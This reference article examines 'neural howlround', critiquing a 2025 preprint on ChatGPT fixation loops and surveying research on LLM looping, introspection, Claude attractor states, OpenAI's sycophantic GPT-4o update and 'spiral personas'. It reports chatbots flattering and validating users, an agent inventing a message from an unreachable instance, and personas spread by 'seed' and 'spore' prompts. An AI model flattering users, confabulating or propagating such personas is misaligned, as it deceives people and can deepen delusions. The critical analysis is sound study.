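# Neural howlround: the term for self-reinforcing chatbot loops and the evidence behind it

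## The term and the two ChatGPT conversations behind it

Neural howlround is a name for a self-reinforcing loop involving an AI chatbot, used with two different meanings. Seth Drake, an independent researcher, coined it in April 2025 for a supposed fault in which a language model gets stuck on a theme while running. Within two months, moderators of r/accelerate, a pro-AI Reddit forum, were applying it to people whose chats had convinced them that they had created a godlike AI or found spiritual truths, as Latin Times (2025) reported. In *The Machinery of Feedback*, the writer Audrey Watters uses the term mainly for chatbots that give users back their own ideas, "validated, regurgitated, magnified, distorted", and mentions the fault inside the model in a parenthesis.

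These are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the other. A model may turn every topic back to recursion without causing delusions in its user. Agreeing with whatever the user says can feed a delusion even when the chatbot moves easily between subjects.

### Tokens, context and two kinds of loop

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the end. The model's weights, the numbers that govern this calculation, come from training and normally stay fixed during inference, when the finished model runs. The context, the text the model receives before each reply, changes during a chat. It can include standing instructions, uploaded files, the user's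 messages and the model's own earlier replies.

By the twentieth exchange, a model has nineteen of its own replies in its input. Text that has dwelt on a subject tends to stay on it, and a model continuing that text will often do the same. In this model-only loop, earlier output shapes later output. The model also processes its instructions again for each reply, which is normal and usually the purpose of having them.

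The other loop forms between a user and a chatbot. The user's belief shapes the chatbot's replies, the replies strengthen the belief, and the user states it more firmly in the next message. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user regardless of the facts, makes this user-chatbot loop easier to enter. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite the evidence. It is one symptom of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disordered thought.

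"AI psychosis" is an informal label for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen with chatbot use. It is "not in any clinical diagnostic manual", said Ashleigh Golden, an adjunct clinical assistant professor of psychiatry at Stanford, in a Washington Post article republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), so researchers who count cases have to define it themselves. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center defined it as "psychosis linked with AI chatbot use" and found 28 cases among 215,712 mental health patients, according to *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (*Psychiatric News*, 2026). In 64% of those cases, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms.

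### Howlround in a sound system

"Howlround" is a British term for audio feedback. A microphone picks up the sound of a loudspeaker, an amplifier boosts it, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks it up again. Whether the sound grows or fades depends on the loop gain, the factor by which each trip around the loop multiplies the signal. After 20 trips, a signal with a loop gain of 1.1 is about 6.7 times as strong as it was at the start, while one with a gain of 0.9 has fallen to about 0.12 of its starting strength.

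A small difference in gain thus determines whether an echo fades or grows into a howl. Engineers express the threshold, a gain of exactly 1, as 0 decibels (dB). *In-the-Loop Training of Deep Feedback Cancellation for Hearing Aids* (Voit and Doclo, 2026) explains that a hearing aid is stable if its closed-loop gain stays below 0 dB at every frequency and may howl otherwise. The paper assumes a processing delay of 10 milliseconds, so 20 passes through the loop take about a fifth of a second. A howl stops growing only when the equipment can get no louder.

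A loop below the threshold can still amplify sound considerably. If someone keeps speaking into a system with a gain of 0.9, the returning copies can add up (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) to as much as ten times the original level. The sound then gets no louder and fades once the person stops speaking, whereas above the threshold the howl continues. Anyone who applies the metaphor to a chatbot needs to know whether the loop is amplifying persistent input from outside or keeping itself going.

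### The preprint

Drake (2025), in *'Neural howlround' in large language models*, asserts the second. The paper is a 27-page preprint with a single version, dated 7 April 2025. Its two references are on gender bias in word embeddings and human cognitive biases in AI, and neither deals with how a model behaves over a long conversation. Drake thanks ChatGPT in the acknowledgments for assistance in developing the paper. The preprint includes some equations and proposes a correction, the "attenuator", which Drake had not yet tried on a working system. Its only empirical evidence is two case studies, so it is best read as a case report.

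Drake's formal name for the condition is "recursive internal salience misreinforcement". Salience means the importance that a model supposedly gives a topic, though the preprint provides no way to measure it. In a comparison with a neighboring failure, Drake describes neural howlround by four features:

- Its core is a self-reinforcing loop of inference that the model cannot escape.
- It is local, affecting some topics and not the model's whole way of weighing things.
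- It starts when part of the salience weighting gets trapped in an overweighted state that perpetuates itself.
- Once it has set in, the model processes all new input through the same filter.

A related failure, "runaway biased salience escalation", distorts the weighting of everything and can start with a user's influence. Drake also distinguishes neural howlround from model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when developers train models on other models' output.

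Drake also sees apparent parallels with cognitive rigidity, fixation and executive dysfunction in people with autism spectrum disorder, but this comparison adds no evidence to that from the two chats.

### Instances C, A and N

The two conversations followed an earlier, long one between Drake and a ChatGPT instance that the preprint labels C. It covered recursion, warp theory, personhood and the self, volition and the nature of perception. Drake does not name the underlying model. The conversation ended when it reached the context limit, the most text the system could handle in one chat. To continue it, Drake copied the raw text from the browser and uploaded it to a ChatGPT project, a workspace where several chats share files and instructions. Drake then added a project-level instruction to use the files as source material and to "build on" the conversations in them, and opened two new chats,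 A and shortly afterwards N. The two ran over the same period and at times in parallel.

Agent N behaved normally until recursion came up. From then on, it related nearly everything to recursion, its replies grew steadily longer, and it referred to C, sometimes when Drake had not mentioned it. When Drake tried to break the pattern by changing the subject, N could discuss other things, but its answers were short and flat, and any topic even slightly connected with recursion led it back to recursion.

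Agent A behaved differently. Its first reply ignored Drake's question and continued a discussion of warp field mechanics from the uploaded transcript. Drake assumed this was normal and went along with it. When recursion came up, A did not fixate on it, although its sentences became shorter and more direct. Later, Drake suggested that N leave a message for A in the project's memory, and asked A to read it. A replied that it had found a message from C, addressed to A by name or at least directly. Drake points out that this was impossible, since C was no longer accessible and had never coexisted with A. Soon after, the chat began to freeze. After sending a message, Drake had to close the browser window, rejoin the session and send another message to get a response.

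Drake eventually removed both the file and the instruction, and according to the preprint, both agents improved immediately. Drake postulates that ChatGPT had attached the instruction to every input instead of giving it once at the start, so the topics in the file gained importance with each turn. The preprint reports no check of this explanation.

### Following the file

The same events have a more ordinary explanation. Drake gave ChatGPT a transcript full of recursion and selfhood and told it to build on that transcript, and it did. A's first reply already continued the file, before A had any earlier replies to feed back on, so a model-only loop could not have produced it. N's habit of bringing up C doesn't require a loop either, because the project file was made up of C's words. A model that cannot find the text it has been told to read may well invent one, which could explain the message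 from C, an obvious author to choose given the transcript.

The recovery also fits this account. After Drake removed the file and the instruction, N's own replies about recursion would still have been in its chat. If those replies had been driving the fixation, it would probably have persisted for a while or faded over several turns. Instead it stopped at once, as it would if an outside push had been removed. This evidence is not decisive, because turning down an amplifier also stops a howl, and the instruction may have been the amplifier. Drake also removed the file and the instruction together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Rereading alone cannot be the cause, because chatbots reread standing instructions in every long conversation and mostly do not get stuck.

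The case is also hard to reconcile with the definition, which describes a state without escape. N could talk about other subjects, though poorly, and both agents recovered as soon as Drake changed the project settings.

A's freezing is even weaker evidence. Drake calls it "salience collapse", a condition in which all options carry equal weight and the agent keeps processing without reaching an answer. But if every token were equally probable, the software would still pick one after another, and the user would see gibberish. A chat that hangs until the user reopens the window looks more like a browser or connection fault, and the preprint gives no reason to rule one out.

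Drake anticipates skepticism and bases much of the reply on how A and N described their states. They used similar terms, "without prompting or prior exposure to each other's responses". Drake allows that the similarity might come from quirks of the model but thinks chance would have produced more varied metaphors. Drake concludes that the failures "are real and reproducible".

The two agents' accounts were not independent, so they ought to resemble each other. The agents ran on the same service (and, as far as the preprint indicates, the same model), talked to the same user about the same subjects, and had the same transcript and instruction. Drake had even tried to pass a message from one to the other. Both used mirrors, a common image for recursion, with A writing of a hall of mirrors and N of a mirror maze. Oddly, they used this image for opposite conditions, although it should have differed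 if it tracked the inner state. For A, every reflection mattered equally and nothing stood out, while for N, every reflection was the same thought and nothing else counted.

Research on how alike chatbots sound also suggests that a common breakdown explains little of the similarity between A and N. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and reported that they fell into two clusters, the larger centered on time as a river. On that view, even different models converge on stock images. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the two clusters and argues that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. That would also explain much of the similarity between A and N, since both had been asked to analyze their own behavior.

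The model may also have tended toward the subject. A commenter under *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model of the time, tended toward certain themes, including recursion, and that people met the same ideas in chats with no shared history. This is one person's impression, and Drake may have used another model, but a chat without the files would have tested the possibility.

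The main thing missing is a comparison. One could open fresh chats with no file, with the file but no instruction, and with a transcript about gardening instead of the one about recursion. One could then run each version several times and count the off-topic mentions of the theme in every reply. A steady rate would suggest that the model was following its context, while a rate that climbed turn after turn and stayed up after the file was removed would be much better evidence for a loop. Drake reports no such count and did not publish the chat logs. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) measures how often various reasoning models (LLMs that write out intermediate steps before answering) get caught in loops on various benchmarks, and marks where in a transcript each loop begins. That work shows that models can get stuck in their own text, but not that Drake's agents did.

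Drake advises against deliberately reproducing the event because doing so might distress an entity capable of introspection, cause "irreversible degradation" or force a full system reset. The worry about degradation or a reset does not fit how these systems run, since a chat normally leaves the weights unchanged and a new one starts from the same model. It also does not fit this case, in which deleting a file and an instruction fixed the problem. Without deliberate attempts to reproduce the event, the claim that it is reproducible rests on two chats from a single project.

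### The agents' "self-analysis"

After the recovery, Drake asked both agents to analyze what had happened, and the preprint quotes their answers at length. A distinguishes "recursive entrapment" from "salience collapse" and describes what each feels like. N's answer is a sort of prose poem headed "How Neural Howlround Felt". In it, N writes that the loop felt "like certainty" rather than like being trapped, while the outside world began to dim. N then tells Drake, "This is why your paper is brilliant", and gives permission to use the words.

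N's answer already contained the name of the condition and a compliment to the paper about it, so N had encountered the theory before giving its account. Something similar seems to have happened with A. A wrote that after salience collapse "I may still struggle to reweight priorities for a short time", and the preprint defines that state as one in which an agent will "struggle to reweight priorities for a period of time". One wording presumably derives from the other. Either A was repeating the definition, or Drake built the definition from A's output and then printed the same output as support. Drake does write that conversations with the agents led to some of the paper's insights.

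Even when a model isn't flattering the user, its account of its inner life may not come from introspection. It can read the chat above, see the fixation there as an outsider could, and write a fluent account of having been fixated. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) defines introspection in a way that excludes such accounts. A report must be accurate and must depend on the internal state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's own visible output. The model must also have registered the state before putting it into words. Some reports that look introspective are confabulations, which are plausible but made up, and even an accurate report may only repeat what the model learned in training.

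Meeting these conditions takes an experiment like the one in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), where researchers alter a model's hidden states, keep the visible text the same, and compare the model's reports with those from unaltered runs. If the reports change, the text cannot be the reason. Drake had no access to ChatGPT's hidden states, and the visible text was full of clues that could explain its reports.

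The subject of the chats probably mattered as well. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models report subjective experience when prompts direct their attention to their own processing. Drake had discussed recursion, being and introspection with these agents for a long time before asking how it had felt.

Self-reports may still carry some information. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence. Models sometimes predict their own behavior better than other models can, but they show no privileged access when researchers question them about their understanding of language. *Don't Ask* (2026) examines models' numerical ratings of their own states. Pushing a model's internal activity in an emotional direction shifts the rating, so there is some causal link, but the rating often tracks a different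 state better than the one in question, and asking disturbs the state being measured. The paper recommends trusting a self-report as a measure only after showing that it tracks the state as it was before the question.

The encouraging results come from settings where the experimenters can check the answer. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models on a task that gave them preferences without stating what those preferences were. With sustained training, the models began to report the preferences accurately, though nobody had trained them to do so. The researchers also saw the representations of those preferences move to earlier layers of the models as training went on. Drake had no known state to compare with N's account of certainty and a dimming world.

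## The proposed mechanism and correction formula, checked

Drake blames the two ChatGPT cases on an instruction reapplied with every message, which supposedly makes a chatbot interpret each exchange "through an increasingly biased lens". Drake writes the failure as

P(Oₜ | Iₜ) → P(Oₜ₊₁ | Iₜ₊₁) + α f(W_max)

Here Oₜ is the model's output at time t, Iₜ is its input, and P(Oₜ | Iₜ) is the probability of that output given that input. The symbol α is an "over-reinforcement coefficient", W_max is "the most heavily weighted output state", and f(W_max) is the accumulated reinforcement. The probability of a response at the next turn is what it would otherwise have been, plus a term that depends on the output state that already has the most weight.

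### Problems with the feedback formula

W has no fixed meaning. It is an output state in the formula, the salience of a topic in much of the discussion, and one of the "probabilistic model weights" in the correction. An output is a piece of text. Salience would be a quantity, but Drake does not define it. A model's learned weights stay fixed during an ordinary chat, so the conversation cannot increase them. The most charitable reading is that W means attention, the numbers a model computes for each new token to set how much each earlier token contributes. Attention does change as a chat grows, but Drake does not tie W to it.

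The formula's probabilities also do not sum to one. Suppose three possible outputs have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the bonus for the first is 0.2. The total is now 1.2. The formula omits softmax, the operation a real model uses at the end of each step to convert raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. With softmax, one token's probability can rise only if others fall.

A more basic gap is that the formula contains no feedback loop. It would need a rule by which one turn's output changes W_max in the next. Drake also doesn't specify f or give a value for α. The preprint mentions a "critical threshold" beyond which the distortion perpetuates itself, but nobody could calculate that threshold from the formula the way an engineer can calculate the loop gain of a sound system.

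The premise about instructions is doubtful too. When a model rereads a single copy of an instruction, only its replies are added to the context. New copies pasted in with every message would have accumulated there and might have mattered. Other research suggests that standing instructions tend to lose influence as a chat goes on. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) cites work in which models drifted from their instructions within a few rounds of dialogue. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions a similar result for Llama 2 70B, which drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of chatting with itself.

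Drake also names several internal parts, including a "Salience Mapping Network", a "Priority Resolution Framework" and an "Entropy Stabilisation Layer", but does not identify them in any real model. Most current chatbots are transformers, which consist mainly of attention and feed-forward layers. The standard transformer design has no components with these names.

### The attenuator

Drake's remedy, the attenuator, is supposed to reduce overweighted items while the model runs. It computes a correction, β, from the largest weight (written W here for short):

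β = τₐ e^(−γW) + τ_b φ(W) + τ_c log(1 + W)

The exponential term is meant to act early, φ in the middle range and the logarithm at the top. Each τ is a gate that opens gradually as W passes a threshold ε:

τ = sigmoid(ρ(W − ε))

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and ρ sets how sharply it does so. Drake recommends thresholds of 0.625, 0.775 and 0.875 for the three gates. The correction then changes the weight:

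W_new = W(1 − β)

A positive β therefore lowers the weight and a negative β raises it. A later version multiplies each term by a tuning factor, θ, and the whole expression by another, Θ.

The trouble comes from φ, which Drake adapted from a standard function, the inverse hyperbolic secant. The printed definition is φ(x) = ln(1/x + √(1/x²) − 2), and because the square root of 1/x² is just 1/x for positive x, this simplifies to

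φ(x) = ln(2/x − 2)

This is zero at x = 2/3, negative above that, and falls without limit as x approaches 1. It is undefined at 1, although the preprint includes 1 in the permitted range. A misplaced square-root sign doesn't seem to explain this, because with the −2 under the root, the function would have no real value above about 0.71, and Drake says φ was designed to let the attenuator go below the axis.

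The following table is this reference's calculation, not a result from the preprint. It uses natural logarithms, γ = 1, ρ = 20 for every gate, all θ and Θ equal to 1, and Drake's thresholds. It applies the correction only to the largest weight because multiplying all the weights by the same factor would leave their proportions unchanged.

| Starting weight | β | New weight, as printed | New weight, with the sign of β reversed |
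|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | −0.59 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 0.995 | −3.54 | 4.52 | −2.53 |

As printed, the formula damps moderately high weights but amplifies the extreme ones it is meant to correct, with the change at about 0.82. A second pass would then fail, because φ has no real value for a weight of 1.43. The amplification does not depend on choosing ρ = 20. With ρ = 1, a weight of 0.9 still rises to about 1.12. Any positive settings amplify weights close enough to 1, because φ falls without limit while the other two terms stay finite.

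Drake seems to read the curve with the opposite sign, treating values below the axis as suppression. He warns, for instance, that a high τ_c can bend the curve upward and "reinforce high-weight concepts", but in the printed equation an upward bend means more damping. Reversing the sign replaces one fault with another, because 0.7 then rises to 0.98. Reversing φ alone makes all three terms damp high weights, as Drake describes, but turns 0.9 into about −1.07, and it is unclear what a negative salience would mean.

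Drake says in one sentence both that the paper has demonstrated the attenuator's usefulness and that the attenuator "remains a theoretical construct" in need of empirical testing. The preprint's plot of the attenuator in operation uses fixed sample values. Running the equation on a few numbers would have shown the problem.

### Repetition before 2025

According to the preprint, these failure modes were "previously unexamined in the literature". The names may be new, but researchers had studied models that get stuck repeating their own text for years. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces the subject back to 2018 and credits a 2020 paper on "neural text degeneration" with drawing broad attention to it.

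An early study, *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), measured self-reinforcement directly. It took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources (Wikipedia, books and random strings of tokens), repeated each sentence up to 100 times in a model's input, and recorded the probability the model gave to the sentence's tokens at each repetition. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. With further repetitions, the probability rose almost steadily before leveling off; for sentences that were more probable at the start, it rose faster and leveled off higher. The following year, *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* found that even one repeated token can set off the effect.

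This is solid evidence that text can reinforce itself. It doesn't support Drake's mechanism, since the learned weights stayed fixed and no instruction was involved. It also concerns exact copying, while agent N kept returning to a theme in new words.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models made the old problem of looping prominent again. Pipis and colleagues gave open models problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and sampled 20 responses per problem at each setting. They counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. When the software always picked the most likely token, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, compared with 4% for the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. Picking tokens more randomly reduced looping,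 and most models looped more on harder problems.

The gap between student and teacher suggests that imperfect learning is a major cause. To see how, the researchers trained a small transformer to navigate a graph with a start, a junction and five branches, only one of which led to the goal. At each point, the training examples moved toward the goal 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't tell which branch is right will spread the 70% over all five, or 14% each. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely single move, so a model that always takes the most likely move will go back every time. The trained model often got caught in this loop. Unlike a howl, such a loop can last without anything building up.

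Real models also showed growth. Their next-token probabilities looked fairly normal when a loop began, but the models became increasingly confident as the repetition continued. The researchers call this a catalyst that can strengthen a loop that has some other cause. They reproduced it in the graph task by making one training example in a thousand a pure loop. The probability of going back then climbed toward 1 as a loop went on, whereas it stayed roughly constant without those examples. Drake maintains that neural howlround needs no bias in the training data, but the runaway growth in this experiment depended on a small one.

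A further test shows that a model's choices can persist without self-reinforcement. When all branches in the task were equally good, the model's favorite stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Its second choice stayed the same on 60%, although the model never took that branch and so had no record of taking it. A habit that looks like feedback can therefore be partly a fixed quirk of what the model has learned. N's steady return to recursion could have had a similar source.

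*Circular Reasoning* adds looping rates for a wider set of models. Its test, LoopBench, has 700 problems of seven types, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes, all chosen because they provoke loops. A numerical loop is a cycle of digits, and a statement loop is a repeating sentence or passage. The table gives the rates for a few models, with AIME 2025 problems for comparison.

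| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total on LoopBench | Total on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0% |

The high rates come from problems designed to trap these models, so they don't measure how often the models loop in ordinary use. The paper found no significant link between a model's size and its looping. Pipis and colleagues did find one, but the two studies used different problems and settings.

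The same paper examined the internals of two open models. Just before a statement loop, a model often reached an impasse and wrote a run of sentences beginning with words such as "But" or "Wait". The sentences repeated in meaning before they repeated word for word. Once the exact repetition started, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero. Attention normally concentrates on the beginning of a text and on its latest tokens. As copies filled the recent text, they received more and more attention, which made another copy more likely.

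Of all this work, the attention finding comes closest to Drake's proposed mechanism, because something one might call salience does rise as the output repeats. But that rise occurred within single answers to hard problems, and in text the model had just written. The finding does not support the idea that rereading an instruction builds up its weight, and the paper did not study open-ended conversations.

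### Redirecting a settled loop

If N was in a loop, changing the subject should have had some chance of getting it out. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much inserted text it takes to get a model out of a loop. He fed the output of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, back to it for 30 steps, inserted a passage partway through, and sorted the later text into clusters of similar content. A run counted as switched if it ended in a different cluster from a matching run with no insertion.

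When each output was added to a growing transcript, inserting about 40 tokens of text written to fit the conversation switched roughly half the runs to a different cluster. That overstates the insertion's effect, because random token selection alone led two undisturbed runs from the same prompt to end in different clusters about 35% of the time. With 400 tokens, the largest amount tested in this series, the effect beyond chance was about 32 percentage points. Off-topic text had little effect in this kind of loop, which at least resembles the way N drifted back to recursion after Drake had changed the subject.

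Lasting change depended on how much text the loop retained. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion moved about 36% of runs out of their original cluster and kept them out through the last step. When it kept everything, the share passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500. At high doses, repeating one passage was less effective (54–58%) than mixing different passages (74–79%). Kaplanski suggests that a model recovers more easily from repetition. That fits poorly with the theory that repeating the same instruction traps the model, although the insertions were not standing instructions.

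The rule for updating the context mattered just as much. If each output replaced the previous text, nearly every insertion seemed to work, but only because the inserted passage had become the next input. When the model received the passage once and its own reply became the next input, switching fell to 12–32%. A loop's stability therefore depends partly on the software around the model. The results support the general idea that a model's text can keep it on a course. They also fit the simpler account of Drake's case, in which a change to the project files changed the model's input. Kaplanski cautions that the clusters describe the text and do not prove that the model has matching internal states. He repeated the work on only one other model, also from OpenAI.

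### Paired Claude models and "spiritual bliss"

The best-known example of thematic drift comes from conversations between two copies of a chatbot. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes connecting two copies and giving them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence, and then to effusive gratitude. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

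Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to move toward, and reported that it had emerged without intentional training. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role. But when the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase.

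In *Claude Finds God*, Jake Eaton, interviewing Anthropic's Bowman and Fish, described the two Claudes as converging in "some sort of feedback loop". Ko and Geiping summarize one proposed explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies and the small increases compound. This loop is more plausible than Drake's because it specifies what circulates, but they present it only as a potential mechanism. In their own experiment, copies of the same model debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. The conversations began in a similar place and ended in regions characteristic of each model, even when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones. Where a conversation settles therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

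A later test of spiritual bliss supports the same conclusion. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran five 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven models and had one of the seven, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify the phases. Sonnet, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual phases in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. All seven had the same open-ended prompt, so neither a standing prompt nor a long conversation is enough to produce the drift.

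These conversations resemble N's fixation more closely than repeated digits do, since the models kept to a theme while varying the words. They are good evidence that chatbots can lead each other toward a subject without a human steering them. They do not show that reapplied instructions cause this drift, and N, unlike these models, was talking to a person, who had supplied a transcript about recursion. The drift was not obviously harmful, since the models gave safe answers to dangerous requests at least as often afterward as before. An exchange about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so the spiritual content may have had little to do with the change.

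## How forum moderators and commentators took up the term

Drake's preprint concerned a fault in a model, but it appeared just as public attention was turning to how chatbots affected their users. In late April 2025, a Reddit user started a thread called "Chatgpt induced psychosis", and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much. In early May, Rolling Stone ran a widely shared story about people who had developed spiritual delusions after long use of chatbots.

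### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described the model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

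In its second statement, OpenAI also explained how this happened. Late in training, a model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

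Here the feedback works through training. Users reward agreement, and the next version agrees more. That can make a user-chatbot loop easier to enter, but this update explains little of what people were reporting. It was available for less than a week, so it cannot have started a delusion that was already growing in early April. It also cannot explain the behavior of agents A and N, because the preprint is dated 7 April, before the update. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may well have been sycophantic too, and OpenAI says its staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

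### The r/accelerate bans

The founders of r/accelerate, a pro-AI subreddit, set it up as an alternative to more skeptical technology forums, according to Latin Times. It welcomes the "singularity", a predicted point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition. In June 2025, 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reported that the subreddit's moderators had announced they had been quietly banning people who believed they had "made some sort of incredible discovery or created a god or become a god". The moderators called these people "schizoposters", an insult derived from schizophrenia. They reported "over 100" bans and said they had seen an "uptick" in such users that month.

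One moderator called LLMs "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for excessive flattery) that reinforced "unstable and narcissistic personalities". Corgana, a commenter on the forum network Lemmy, copied another passage from the article, in which a moderator said the bans were quiet because "we're not qualified and it never goes well". That moderator also complained about posts linking to long, rambling instructions that made a chatbot behave like a god.

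The forum called these users "Neural Howlround" posters, after the preprint. The moderators applied the term to people who get stuck, whereas Drake had applied it to the model. Drake's chats probably would not have counted as howlround on the forum, since Drake noticed N's fixation on recursion and tried to change the subject. The moderators describe the banned users as having embraced the theme and publicized it. Shared vocabulary may explain the connection, since Latin Times lists "recursive AI" among the things these users said they had developed.

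The instructions for producing a god resemble Drake's uploaded transcript because in both cases the model was following a text its user had supplied. The user's text explains what the chatbot wrote, but not why anyone believed it.

The bans are weak evidence of harm. The figure comes from the moderators, who gave no criteria, diagnoses or total number of posters to compare it with. A banned poster may have believed the post, been joking or let a chatbot write it. The cause is even harder to infer from a ban. In the passage that Corgana copied, the moderator also regretted "how many mentally unwell people are attracted to the topic of AI". If mentally unwell people are drawn to the topic, a forum about AI will attract many of them even if chatbots do no harm. The reported rise is also ambiguous, because the press stories in May could have made moderators quicker to recognize such posts.

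The moderators' enthusiasm for AI gives their testimony some weight, since they had little reason to make chatbots look dangerous. Corgana made much the same point. Another commenter replied that the moderators had written off the people with the worst symptoms without questioning their own beliefs. The announcement is decent evidence that such posts had become a nuisance on one forum, but it provides almost no information about how common the delusions were.

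### A moral panic and a real problem

*One flew over Latent Space*, an essay in the newsletter Good Internet, questions whether the "Neural Howlround" posts were serious or trolling. Futurism had called the phenomenon "extremely widespread" and cited Rolling Stone for the claim that it was overrunning parts of social media. The essay's author checked the Rolling Stone story and found that it gave no numbers and relied mostly on people commenting in the Reddit thread. Even so, the author thought the anecdotes were piling up and amounted to more than an isolated case.

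The same essay contrasts these delusions with those that spread on social media. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory puzzled over the same clues together, whereas a chatbot can build a private mythology from one person's thoughts without anyone else having to find it convincing.

The July 2025 LessWrong post on ChatGPT psychosis mentioned earlier took a similar middle position. Its author saw the hallmarks of a moral panic. More than 100 million people were using ChatGPT every day, so by chance alone some would have a first psychotic break around the time they started using it. Journalists liked the story, and both AI critics and therapists had reasons to promote it.

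Yet the author also thought there was a real problem and blamed much of it on training by human approval. Users rate a reply on the spot, so the model isn't penalized for advice that pleases them today but alienates their friends next month. The author thought memory between chats made matters worse, because a new chat normally gives the user a fresh start, but a chatbot that remembers the user can carry on where it left off. People also often talk to chatbots alone, with nobody else to notice when a conversation goes wrong. The author suggested switching memory off in a random share of chats and asking users to rate conversations again weeks later. These ideas came from reading and experience, and nobody had tested whether they would help.

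Memory is the closest of these explanations to Drake's setup, since Drake had carried an old conversation into new chats by hand. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it increased sycophancy in general.

### Spiral personas

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) described such users much more fully. Lopez went through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases by hand. All of them involved a "spiral persona", a chatbot character, often mystical and preoccupied with recursion and spirals, that a user had come to treat as a being. Lopez does not use Drake's term, and regards psychosis as the exception among these cases.

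The post tells the typical course month by month, though Lopez warns that the timing varied and that the order is partly for the sake of the story:

- In April 2025, the user reports having "awakened" ChatGPT, sometimes with a prompt found online.
- In May, the user introduces the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto. The account's earlier interests fade, and the pair, who call themselves a "dyad", often become romantic.
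- In June, they take up a project, such as founding a forum, campaigning for AI rights or writing treatises on consciousness.
- By July, the chatbot is writing nearly all of the posts, and some personas hold long exchanges with each other through their users' accounts.
- In August, the activity dies down. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August, although it brought the model back a few days later after users campaigned for it. Some users had already recovered, most often because the chatbot told too blatant a lie.

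Two kinds of text help personas spread. A "seed" is a short prompt, usually a paragraph or two, meant to bring out a persona of this type in someone else's chatbot. A "spore" is a longer text that records information about one persona so that it can continue in a new chat or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, and about half of them produced something similar.

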